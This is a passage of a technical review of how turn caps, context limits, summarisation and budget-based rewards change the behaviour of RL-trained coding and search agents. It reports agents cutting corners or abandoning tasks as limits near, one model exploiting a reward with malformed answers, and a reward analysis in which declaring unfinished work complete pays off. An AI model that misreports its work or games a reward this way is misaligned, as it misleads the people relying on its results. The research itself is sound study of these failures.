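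Among attempts at the same validation task by the same version of the model, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own check also passed more often, by 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). More exploration made no clear difference (0.7 points, interval −1.9 to 3.7). Comparing attempts at the same task removes differences in task difficulty, but an agent may be more likely to write a check when its attempt is already going well. If checking did cause the 4.2-point difference, GRPO would struggle to detect a gain of about that size in a few episodes.

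### Retrying when the grader gives feedback

It is unclear from the Xiaomi results whether agents can still check their work under a tight cap. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained under a 20-turn cap to write programs along with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. Some tasks used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and others used Nagini, a verifier for Python. A verifier checks a program for every possible input and reports which parts of the proof fail.

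In this setup, the agent can submit more than once in the same episode. After each submission it sees its score and the verifier's messages, and it keeps the best result. The table compares the first quarter of each run's held-out episodes with the last quarter.

| Task | First submission succeeds | Tries again after a failure | Eventually succeeds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, code and proof | 52.8% → 66.9% | 87.6% → 99.4% | 38.2% → 53.7% |
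| Dafny, proof only | 46.8% → 42.9% | 91.4% → 97.9% | 42.9% → 47.2% |
| Nagini, code and proof | 58.7% → 82.5% | 83.0% → 100% | 27.6% → 89.3% |
| Nagini, proof only | 0.7% → 19.4% | 85.0% → 99.2% | 9.1% → 48.8% |

Early in training, agents gave up after 9% to 17% of failed first submissions, but late in training they almost never did. They also became more likely to change the program before resubmitting it, so most of these retries were real attempts to fix it.

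Ma and colleagues report that their mid-sized models often found the right intermediate steps for a proof but reached the tight turn cap before finishing it. Agents trained under a tight cap therefore don't always learn to give up.

The incentives here favour persistence much more than those in repository repair. The verifier that gives feedback also determines most of the reward, so a failed check is almost always informative, with d close to 1 and f close to 0. A failed submission only uses up a turn, unless the agent submits the same program again, which reduces its score by 0.25. An agent that never submits gets −1.5. Ma and colleagues added this penalty because, without it, the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first twenty updates.

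A Dafny agent also knows that its submission has failed. A repair agent has to decide whether to run one more test without knowing whether its patch is wrong, and it can't undo its submission. The Dafny results show that agents can learn to keep trying after a failed submission, but they are weaker evidence about whether agents will look for errors before submitting.

### Rewarding tests that catch mistakes

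The number of test runs doesn't show whether the tests could have caught an error. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found that the median test their agent wrote before training contained no assertions (statements that compare a program's behaviour with what it should be), so it could reveal a crash but not a wrong answer.

Extra checking did little good in one experiment, where the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. During each audit, it could read the repository, run tests and revise the patch. Between 78% and 85% of the audits led to no change in the code. This procedure solved 36.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while a single-attempt procedure solved 37.8% with less than a quarter of the steps. If audits during training go the same way, a pass-or-fail reward gives the agent almost no reason to keep doing them.

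Mohsin and colleagues then tested a reward that also covers the agent's tests. They trained three runs from the same model, on the same tasks and for the same number of updates. The system made faulty variants of each patch and checked whether the agent's test rejected them. Precision is the share of correct patches among those the agent's tests accepted.

| Reward | Issues solved on first attempt | Precision of the agent's tests |
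|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct patches and useful tests | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with extra credit for the assertions that caught faults | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding only correct patches improved the patches but hardly changed the precision of the tests. Adding a reward for useful tests raised precision by another 10 points. This is the best evidence that training does little to improve checks it doesn't reward, although it concerns the quality of tests, not how many the agent runs. An agent whose tests are this poor may lose little by dropping them, which is another reason not to treat the 45% fall in Tang and colleagues' run as an equal loss of useful checking.

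The supervised training before these runs shows that agents can submit earlier without skipping tests. Mohsin and colleagues trained the model to imitate selected transcripts, giving more weight to shorter ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the average number of steps before the first submission fell from 62.5 to 56.0, while the share of episodes with a test run after the fix rose slightly, from 91.9% to 93.1%. Steps also fell and testing rose on four other benchmarks. The agent also read more files before its first edit, so it appears to have saved steps elsewhere.

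### An experiment that could find the cause

A controlled test would train the same model on the same tasks under several turn caps, perhaps 40, 60 and 150, with token and time limits loose enough not to interfere. It would treat unfinished episodes the same way in every run and repeat each setting several times. Half of the runs would also reward useful tests. For each episode, researchers would record how many turns remained after the last edit, which tests the agent ran after it, and whether that edit left the patch correct.

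If agents test less because they run short of turns, testing should fall more under the shorter caps, mostly in episodes with few turns left. If they test less because their patches have improved, testing should fall mainly for patches that are already correct, whatever the cap. If they test less because testing earns no reward, it should fall even when the patch is wrong and plenty of turns remain, and rewarding useful tests should prevent much of the fall.

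No published study seems to train the same coding agent under different caps and count the checks it runs. Golubev and colleagues come close, but they changed the context length and the tasks along with the cap. Tang and colleagues capped every run at 60 turns.

Developers can do a version of this that takes less compute, using the logs of a single training run. They can group episodes by the number of turns left after the last edit, then compare how often agents in each group run tests early and late in training. If testing falls as much with 30 turns left as with 3, a shortage of turns probably isn't why the agents are dropping tests.

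## Summarising and hurrying as the context window fills

An agent can fill its context window while it still has plenty of turns. If the window holds C tokens, the prompt takes up P and the average turn adds c, the episode can last at most

(C − P) / c

turns. With a window of 65,536 tokens, a prompt of 5,536 and 1,000 tokens per turn, that is 60 turns.

Now suppose the agent starts by reading ten files, one per turn, at 4,000 tokens each. That leaves 20,000 tokens, enough for 20 ordinary turns, so the episode ends after 30 turns instead of 60. With a cap of 60 turns and no token limit, the same reading would leave 50 turns. The agent could print all ten files with one command, which would save nine turns but no tokens. A turn cap therefore favours reading in large batches, while a token limit favours narrow searches that print little.

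Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, ran Seed-OSS-36B with 32K and 327K context windows. On SWE-bench Verified, it averaged 25.8 tool calls and a 43.6% resolve rate with the smaller window, and 49.5 calls and 55.2% with the larger one. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search, it averaged 3.8 calls with the smaller window and 10.8 with the larger. So a small window can shorten episodes as much as a tight turn cap.

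### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near the end of its window

The best-known account of an agent hurrying as its context window filled is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, was the first model it had used that kept track of its own context window. As it approached its own estimate of the limit, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes faster. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

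The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise estimates even though they were wrong. It wrote more notes to files as the window filled, and sometimes spent more tokens on notes than on the problem. It also ran many tool calls in parallel early on and became more cautious near the limit.

Telling the model at the start not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated the instruction at the end of the prompt. Cognition also enabled a context window of 1 million tokens but capped use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally.

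This separates the length of the history from the space that appears to remain in the context window. After 150,000 tokens, a model with a 200,000-token window has 50,000 left, while one with a million-token window appears to have 850,000. If a long history alone caused the shortcuts, they should have occurred in both cases.

Training with a hard token limit would reward this behaviour. If an episode that fills the window earns nothing, the agent should submit with some margin to spare, since stopping 10,000 tokens early may barely reduce the reward, while running slightly over forfeits all of it. Cognition suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to store information outside its context and to anticipate how many tokens its tool calls would produce.

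But Cognition studied only the finished model and didn't compare versions trained with and without a limit. The model could have learned the habit by imitating transcripts in which someone wraps up before a deadline, and the low estimates could be counting errors. Cognition also gives no figures for how often the shortcuts occurred.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured a related behaviour by giving six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems. The problems needed between 7 and 4,095 moves, all within the models' token limits. Other models then flagged replies that described the task as too long to complete. Giving up for this reason accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 10.7% of those of Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition complained about.

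After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, the flagged replies were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct. The correct ones were 54% longer than correct replies that weren't flagged. When asked afterwards how many tokens the solution had taken, models overestimated by about 24% if their reply was flagged and underestimated by 19% if it wasn't. These results don't show that concern about length caused the errors. The adjustment assumes that extra disks make the puzzle harder by the same amount for every model. A model that has more trouble than others with large puzzles would be flagged more often and also fail more often.

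Igbinedion and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that contained no such complaints, using only puzzles with an even number of disks. On five-disk puzzles, the share of flagged replies fell from 28% to 12%. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, but that is only two more puzzles out of 30. Imitation alone can therefore weaken the habit and perhaps create it. This is another reason not to assume that cut-offs in reinforcement learning caused it in Sonnet 4.5.

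By March 2026, newer Claude models had mostly stopped hurrying as the window filled. That month, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications. An earlier version used Sonnet 4.5, which wrapped up early even when its history was summarised within the same session, so the harness had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic summaries.

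That is one developer's experience with its own models, up to Opus 4.6. No comparable public report seems to cover later Claude models.

### How the final reward reaches a summary

Summarising, usually called compaction, lets an episode continue past the context window. The harness replaces most of the history with a short summary, and the agent carries on from there. If this happens during training, the summary becomes one of the actions the algorithm can reinforce.

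Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, describe a version of GRPO called SUPO that works as follows:

1. The agent works normally until the history passes a threshold, which they set at 95% of the window.
2. The harness deletes the latest tool call and its result, then adds an instruction to summarise.
3. The model writes the summary.
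4. The harness starts a new context that contains only the original prompt and the summary.
5. The agent continues, and summarises again if it needs to, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or summaries.

The deletion in step 2 leaves room for the summary even when a tool result is very long. But the harness has already executed that tool call. If a coding agent's last call edited a file, the edit would remain in the repository, but the agent's context would have no record of it.

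An episode with two summaries gives three segments to train on. The first two end with a summary and the last ends with the answer. The system scores only the answer and applies the episode's advantage A to every token in all three segments:

update = A · Σ_k Σ_t ∇ log π( y(k, t) | prompt, summary k − 1, history since that summary )

Here y(k, t) is token t of segment k, π is the probability the model gave it, and ∇ log π is the change to the model that would make the token more likely. The condition after the bar includes only what the model could see when it wrote the token. In a group of eight episodes with two successes, a summary in a successful episode gets +0.75, the same as the tool calls around it, before SUPO divides by the standard deviation.

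The system has to average rewards over episodes, not segments. Suppose two of eight episodes succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. One success has three segments, and every other episode has one. The average is 0.25 over episodes but 0.4 over segments, so averaging over segments reduces the advantage of both successes from +0.75 to +0.6. When Lu and colleagues averaged over segments, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 49% instead of 53%.

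Several other systems share this basic loop but differ in when they summarise and what they keep. In *CompactionRL* (2026), Li, Hou and colleagues trained two GLM models to write code, and their method is now used in training the larger GLM-5.2. Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* (March 2026) describes the same idea in Composer, the coding model of the code editor Cursor. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the agent chooses when to summarise. Sun and colleagues trained an agent that can also open a branch, a temporary context for one part of the task. When it closes the branch, only a short report goes back to the main context.

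| System | What starts a summary | What the next context contains |
|---|---|---|
| SUPO | History reaches 95% of the window | Original prompt and summary |
| *CompactionRL* | Fewer than 10,240 tokens remain | System prompt, summary and usually the last two turns |
| Composer | History reaches a fixed length | Summary, plan, remaining tasks and number of earlier summaries |
| *AutoCompact* | The agent calls a tool | A context rewritten around the agent's summary |
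| Context-Folding | The agent closes a branch | Main context and the branch's report |

All five give summaries credit through the final result, which is as imprecise a signal for summaries as for any other action. *RECAP* (2026) argues that the final reward supervises summaries only indirectly, and adds a signal for the effect of each one. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FoldAct* that a summary changes everything the agent sees afterwards, so the situations the model trains on also shift as it learns to summarise differently. They compute separate losses for summaries and ordinary actions.

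Li, Hou and colleagues use a value function, which GRPO lacks, so tokens in the same episode can get different advantages. Treating each segment as a separate episode would put the final reward at the end of every segment, as if the first summary had immediately led to success. To correct this, they shrink the advantages in earlier segments according to how many tokens the model wrote afterwards.

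### What trained summaries gain

On BrowseComp-Plus, Lu and colleagues compared SUPO with plain GRPO, both with a 64K window. SUPO allowed two summaries, so its agent could use up to three windows' worth of tokens. It answered 53% of 100 held-out questions, compared with 39% for GRPO, and averaged 19.2 tool calls, compared with 6.7. Much of that gain could come from the larger total token budget. On synthetic function-calling tasks, where both agents had the same total budget, SUPO scored 47.7% with eight 4K windows and GRPO scored 44.5% with a single 32K window. The difference is four tasks out of 128, but SUPO's window was one-eighth the size.

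SUPO masks episodes that reach a limit without a final answer. When Lu and colleagues trained on those episodes as failures instead, the agent stopped summarising, and the success rate among episodes that contained a summary dropped to zero during training. This agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 44%. Episodes with the most summaries are the most likely to run out of steps, so penalising episodes that run out also discourages summarising. Geng and colleagues similarly found in ScienceIDE that penalising cut-off episodes made the agent write less per turn.

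Sun and colleagues give the clearest comparison on coding because every agent starts from Seed-OSS-36B and trains on the same tasks. The table shows their results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Window | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Tool calls after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history | 32K | 43.6% | 48.0% | 27.8 |
| Keeps the full history | 327K | 55.2% | 57.4% | 55.4 |
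| Summarises when full | 32K, up to 10 summaries | 48.8% | 55.0% | 74.9 |
| Uses branches, plain GRPO | 32K, up to 10 branches | 49.2% | 56.4% | 79.5 |
| Uses branches, with penalties | 32K, up to 10 branches | 49.2% | 58.0% | 96.5 |

With training, a small window plus summaries performs nearly as well as a window ten times the size. The last four rows differ by at most 15 tasks out of 500.

The penalties in the last row discourage the agent from filling its context. Once the main context is more than half full, the method subtracts 1 from the reward for tokens in that context, except in turns that open a branch. The reward can't fall below 0, so the penalty only affects successful episodes, where it turns an advantage of +0.75 into −0.25. Smaller penalties apply to work outside a branch's assigned task.

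Under plain GRPO, the share of coding episodes that finished within the context limit fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, while with the penalties it rose to 96.2%. Yet the resolve rates were almost equal. The tests probably also ran on unfinished work, because otherwise 92% of the finished episodes under plain GRPO would have had to be correct, compared with 60% under the penalties. If so, the agent lost little by failing to finish, and the penalties mainly taught it to finish within the limit.

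Li, Hou and colleagues tested their models on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks before and after training, with summaries switched on both times. GLM-4.5-Air's resolve rate rose from 59.8% to 66.4%, and that of the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 50.5% to 56.0%. These gains reflect coding and summarising together. In another test, they left GLM-4.7-Flash untrained and had Qwen3.5-27B write its summaries. This raised the resolve rate to 55.5%, nearly as much as training did, although the average episode had only about one summary. Part of that gain may come from advice rather than memory, because the summary instruction also asks for plausible next steps.

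At Cursor, Cassano and Rush compared Composer's trained summaries with those produced by a carefully tuned prompt of several thousand tokens. Composer's summaries were around 1,000 tokens, compared with an average of more than 5,000 for the prompt's, and needed hardly any instructions. They also halved the error that compaction caused on Cursor's internal coding benchmark. An early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor, and at one point reduced over 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor used the same training recipe for Composer 2.5.

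### Turns and time become the limits

Once an agent can summarise, a full window no longer ends the episode, so the agent has less reason to hurry as the window fills. It is unknown whether this explains the change in Claude models. The other limits still apply. SUPO stops after 100 steps, and in *ContextPilot* (2026), a search agent that summarises at 25,000 tokens is capped at 60 tool calls. Li, Hou and colleagues allow 250 turns and three summaries in evaluation. With a 64K window, three summaries allow roughly 256,000 tokens in total, so an agent that uses 1,000 tokens per turn would reach both limits at about the same time.

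Summaries also use up turns. In SUPO, each summary takes two of the 100 steps, one for the tool call that the harness deletes and one to write the summary, so seven summaries take 14 steps. Agents that summarise also make more tool calls. Before training, Sun and colleagues' summarising agent averaged 77.0 calls per coding task, while the agent with one large window averaged 49.5. Some of the extra calls may be useful exploration, and others may recover information that the summary lost.

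Running time also matters more, because episodes with several summaries can take much longer than others in their group. Li, Hou and colleagues avoid waiting for the slowest episode by running only one per task, which their value function makes possible.

An agent that counts its turns from the history can lose count when a summary replaces that history. Suppose it has used 90 of 100 turns and has just summarised. Its context is nearly empty, which under a plain token limit would mean the episode had barely begun, but it has only 10 turns left. If it learned to hurry when its context was full, it might now start a 12-turn setup that it can't finish.

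Composer's harness carries forward the number of earlier summaries, from which the model can estimate how many tokens it has used but not how many turns. The instruction in *CompactionRL* covers the goal, completed actions, errors, current state and next steps, but doesn't mention a turn count. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents lose count of their turns as a result. The simplest fix is for the harness to add the number of remaining turns after each summary.

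Another option is to delete old tool output without summarising it. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested a method that replaces output older than a fixed number of turns with a placeholder, and found it as efficient as summaries written by a model. The agent's reasoning and tool calls stay in the history, so it can still count its turns. But the history still grows, though more slowly, and eventually reaches the token limit.

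### What summaries leave out

When Cognition relied on Sonnet 4.5's own notes instead of Devin's memory system, performance fell. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. An agent can't easily notice this, because once the history is gone, nothing in its context shows that a requirement is missing. SUPO avoids this failure by copying the original prompt into every new context.

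Agents also lose track of their progress. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the agent compares pairs of students' heights, one pair per call, and counts the pairs in which the later student is taller. Before training, its summary gave the count so far, 28, but not which pairs it had compared. After training, its summary gave a count of 41 and listed (5,7) as the next pair. Those two entries are consistent with each other, but the summary wrongly gave the last pair compared as (4,6) instead of (5,6). In a search example, the untrained agent found the article containing the answer but left it out of its summary.

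Li, Hou and colleagues list file paths, error messages and failed commands as details whose omission from a summary can ruin the rest of a coding episode. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost detail doesn't come back unless the agent finds it again. The agent can usually recover a file path by searching for another turn or two. A record of a failed approach is harder to recover because the repository may hold no trace of it, and the agent can waste many turns trying the same approach again.

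When a summary replaces the agent's history, installed packages and a working test environment stay in the container, but what the agent learned from reading files is lost unless the summary includes it. The agent still needs to know that the environment works and which command runs the tests, or it may spend its remaining turns rebuilding the environment.

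## Whether agents learn to plan around the turns they have left

To plan around a turn cap, an agent has to compare the turns it has left with the turns it needs to finish the task. The harness can provide the number of turns left, but the agent has to estimate how many it needs. It also needs a reason to act on the comparison, which depends on how training scores an episode that reaches the cap before the task is finished.

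### Showing the agent a counter

SWE-Master's step counter prints a line such as "This is step 120 of a maximum of 150. Steps Remaining: 30." Song and colleagues kept the cap at 150 turns throughout reinforcement learning, so the number of steps remaining gave the agent no information beyond the step number. The agent didn't have to count its turns, but it got no practice with any other cap.

The counter didn't make the agent finish sooner either, since its episodes grew longer during training. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent used the extra turns to explore and check its work more thoroughly.

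*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a counter of tool calls on models without training them to use it. The agents answered hard research questions with two tools, web search and a page opener, and could call each up to 100 times. After every result, a module called Budget Tracker showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many it had left. Adding the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

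The agents without the tracker had enough calls. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 14 searches before it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. It had no indication that most of its budget was unused. The table shows the results under tighter limits.

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
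|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Under a limit of 10 calls, the tracker increased searches by 8% and page openings by 82%. The agent read more of what it found, so its strategy changed as well as the length of its episodes. Liu and colleagues also point out that this agent used 40% fewer searches than the one with a limit of 100 calls and no tracker. But the lower limit alone cut searches by 45%, so the tracker doesn't explain that reduction.

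The tracker's advice, rather than the numbers it reports, may have changed the agent's behaviour. Its first message describes several levels of remaining budget and recommends how to use the tools at each one. Later messages include an instruction to make the best use of what is left. An agent could follow this advice without making a plan of its own.

Liu and colleagues go further with a second system, BATS, which instructs the agent to keep a checklist of completed and failed steps. When the agent proposes an answer, a separate check determines, based on the remaining budget, whether to accept it, continue with the current lead or try another. BATS reached higher accuracy with fewer tool calls than the methods they compared it with, but the framework around the model does much of the planning.

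### Estimating what the rest of the task needs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate how much more of their budget they will need. They recorded complete attempts, then replayed each one and asked the same model at every turn how much it still needed. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible to finish within the budget. The tasks were repository repairs with a cap of 160 turns, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, search questions and a warehouse simulation.

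The table gives the results for repository repair. The last column is an F1 score, which is high only if the model flags most failing attempts and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns | Ranges containing the true value | Failure detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 12 | 30.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 21 | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 37 | 23.2% | 52.0% |
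| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 22 | 44.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 63 | 6.5% | 32.8% |

Even the best model's ranges missed the true value more than half the time. The model that gave the best ranges didn't solve the most tasks and was the worst at recognising failure. Most attempts ended well before 160 turns, so these results show how well models predict their own work, not how they behave near a cap.

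Across all four kinds of task, the models underestimated what they needed more often than they overestimated it. In attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last 20% of the budget.

An agent this optimistic might start preparation it can't finish. In the earlier example of setting up a test environment, an agent that expected the setup and each fix to take half as long as they do would start the setup with 13 turns left, even though it needs at least 19 to finish the setup and submit anything. It could waste fewer turns by revising its estimate during the setup, but the models' judgements didn't reliably improve during an attempt. On repository repair, Gemini predicted its own success more accurately over the whole attempt than on the first turn, while Qwen predicted its own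 less accurately.

The warnings are still useful to a harness. Stopping an attempt at the model's first warning that the task is impossible saves 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed attempts would otherwise use, depending on the model, but lowers the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to make these predictions. On Sokoban, supervised training raised its accuracy at judging whether an attempt was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Ranges were harder to learn, and the share containing the true value rose from 10.5% to 47% after supervised training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model either called everything impossible or exploited the reward with badly formatted answers.

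On repository repair, the same two-stage training barely worked. The trained model used the required format in only 53% of its answers and judged feasibility correctly in 29%. Predicting how long a repair will take may be too hard for a small model. But these tests measure the answers a model gives when prompted, and an agent might still adjust its pace sensibly without being able to give a number.

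### Training with a different budget in each episode

Lamb and colleagues trained agents to take their budget into account, which was measured in turns for some agents and in API calls or tokens for others. They treated the remaining budget as part of the environment's state. Each agent saw its total budget in the prompt and its remaining budget after every turn, so its actions could depend on both.

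The system differs from SWE-Master mainly in drawing a random turn budget for each group of episodes. The larger model trained with budgets of 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 turns. After turn 9 it could have as few as one turn left or as many as 20, so it had to rely on the count of remaining turns. All eight episodes in a GRPO group share the same task and budget, so training never compares an episode capped at 10 turns with one capped at 29.

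Lamb and colleagues trained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 in two environments, with a separate model for each environment and type of budget. In AppWorld, the agent carries out everyday tasks by writing Python code, and a block of code uses one turn even if it calls several APIs. In BabyAI, the agent moves through a grid of rooms and sees only a 7-by-7 area in front of it. A turn can contain several moves, but the agent's view doesn't update until it has made all of them.

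The AppWorld budgets were based on the measured usage of an agent trained on task success alone. They range from the 1st to the 90th percentile of that usage, so the tightest was well below what the agent normally needed. The harness stopped the 9B model's AppWorld episodes only after 40 turns, so under all but one of the scoring rules, an agent with a budget of 10 turns could overrun it by 30.

### Five ways to score an overrun

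Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that depend on the budget, five of which cover the main ideas. Let R be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let c be the amount it used divided by its budget, so c = 1.5 means it went 50% over.

- **Trunc** stops the episode before it can exceed the budget and gives R for what the agent has achieved by then.
- **Gate** lets the episode continue and gives R if c ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.
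- **Gate-Neg** gives R if c ≤ 1, and −1 otherwise.
- **Sigmoid-Gate** gives R if c ≤ 1, and R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)) otherwise, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The penalty starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the overrun grows.
- **Dual** gives R if c ≤ 1, and R − 0.5 · min(c − 1, 1) − Λ otherwise. The first penalty grows with the size of the overrun. The second, Λ, is a fixed charge for going over at all.

The system adjusts Λ separately for each budget during training. It starts at 0 and rises whenever more than 5% of episodes with that budget run over. If p is the share that ran over in the latest batch, the rule for the 9B model is

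Λ ← Λ + 0.06 · (p − 0.05)

with Λ kept between 0 and 0.5. If every episode ran over, the charge would reach its maximum after about nine updates.

The table shows what an agent with a budget of 20 turns would get.

| Episode | Trunc | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual, Λ = 0 | Dual, Λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on turn 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails on turn 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
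| Would succeed on turn 22 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Would succeed on turn 30 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Would fail on turn 30 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Gate-Neg gives the agent a reason to quit. Suppose an agent that carries on has a 40% chance of finishing correctly within the budget and a 50% chance of running over. Carrying on is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, while declaring the task complete right away is worth 0 even if the work is wrong. Under Gate, carrying on is worth 0.4.

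Under Sigmoid-Gate, whether an agent should exceed its turn limit depends on its chance of success. An agent that has used its 20 turns without finishing should take two more if they give it a better than 10% chance, but ten more only if they give it a better than 46% chance.

Dual combines a fixed penalty for going over the budget with one that grows with the size of the overrun, because GRPO compares episodes only with others in their group. If all eight episodes in a group run over and fail, the fixed penalty lowers every score equally, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The second penalty still gives higher scores to the episodes that went over by less. When only some episodes stay within the budget, the fixed penalty clearly separates their scores from the rest.

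### Changes in spending and in strategy

Telling an untrained model its budget wasn't enough. With a budget of 36 turns on AppWorld, the 9B model finished only 37% of tasks correctly within the budget, and the 4B model 19%. Training on task success alone improved these results, but the agent used nearly the same number of turns whatever budget the prompt stated. It still used more turns on harder tasks, so that pattern doesn't by itself show that an agent is taking its budget into account.

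The stronger budget-based rewards raised both the share of tasks completed within the budget and the share of episodes that stayed within it. Agents trained with them used more turns and tokens when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. This shows that the agents responded to the budget but doesn't show how, because an agent that worked the same way under every budget and just stopped earlier under a small one would produce the same pattern.

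The number of API calls per turn is better evidence of a changed strategy. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. At 1.9 calls per turn, an agent can make 19 calls in 10 turns, compared with 10 if it makes them one at a time.

The agent trained on task success alone made about one call per turn at every budget. The untrained model made 1.45 calls per turn at a budget of 15, so ordinary training seems to have removed batching that the model already did. This is plausible because seeing each result before choosing the next call helps avoid mistakes, and the agent was not rewarded for saving turns.

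Some of the difference between 1.9 and 1.5 may be a selection effect, because Lamb and colleagues counted only episodes that stayed within the budget. Under a budget of 10, an episode with more calls per turn is more likely to qualify, so the average could rise with tighter budgets even if the agent ignored the budget. Selection can't explain the gap between these agents and the one trained on task success, which hardly varied its calls per turn.

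The prompt for turn budgets advises the agents to batch their calls, putting several in one block, and warns that making one call per turn wastes budget. The agent trained on task success got the same advice and didn't follow it. So the reward led the agents to use a strategy that the prompt had already described. Lamb and colleagues didn't test the prompt and the reward separately, so it is unclear whether the agents would have found batching themselves.

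The transcripts include a few explicit plans. In one BabyAI episode with a 7-turn limit, the agent estimated that its route would take at most 5 turns, sent seven moves in one turn and finished in 4 turns. In an AppWorld training episode with two turns left, another agent noted that it could delete several items in one step and did so.

The agents responded less to budgets of API calls. They made many more calls on hard tasks, but the number changed little with the stated budget. Batching doesn't help here, because every call in a batch counts against the budget. Either the tasks needed most of those calls, or the agents didn't learn which ones they could skip.

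### Letting episodes run over

For each budget, Lamb and colleagues measured how far each reward's success rate within that budget fell below the best reward's. They call the average shortfall mean regret. The table averages it over eight combinations of model size, environment and budget type.

| Reward | Best at a given budget | Within 2 points of the best | Mean regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
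| Trunc | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |

Gate did much better than Trunc, although each episode gets the same reward under either rule. Suppose eight episodes share a budget of 10 turns. Two succeed in time, and six would need 25 turns. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successes get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. Trunc applies the −0.25 to 10 turns in each of the six episodes, while Gate applies it to all 25.

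Some of the extra turns come after the harness has reported that the budget is gone, and training directly discourages the agent from continuing past that point. Slow habits, such as making one call at a time, also appear more often in the longer episodes, so training penalizes them more. Trunc doesn't train the agent on any turns after its budget runs out.

In ScienceIDE, penalising long unfinished episodes led the agent to write less on each turn and run out of turns more often. Lamb and colleagues may have avoided a similar problem by limiting training data with a negative advantage to a quarter of each batch.

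When a budget is so tight that all eight episodes in a group run over, Gate scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one episode solved the task two turns late. Sigmoid-Gate and Dual would reinforce that late success. Yet Gate's mean regret was about the same as theirs, perhaps because the model was also trained with looser budgets, under which it could learn to solve the tasks in time.

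Agents trained with Gate-Neg stayed within their budgets most reliably but completed fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made these agents hesitant near the limit, which fits the incentive to quit. Rewards that penalized every turn from the start did no better than Gate, with mean regrets of 3.75 and 4.31, so early pressure to finish didn't help the agents succeed within the budget.

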